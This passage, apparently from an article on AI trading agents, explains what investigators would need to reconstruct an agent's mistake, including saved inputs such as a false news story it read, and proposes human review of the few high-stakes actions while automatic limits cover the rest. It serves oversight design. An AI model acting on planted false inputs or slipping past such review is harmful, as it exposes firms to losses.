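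To reconstruct an agent's mistake, investigators would need to know the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read before the trade. A log of code changes would not show that the agent had read a false news story. Firms would also have to save the inputs, since a web page may change before anyone investigates.

People can still approve some of an agent's decisions. An agent might take 5,000 actions a day, of which only ten start a new strategy or a purchase above €1 million. A person could review those ten in under an hour, at five minutes each, and automatic limits would cover the rest. The reviewer wouldn't need to understand the whole model to ask why the firm should buy certain shares, how much it could lose and how it would sell them.
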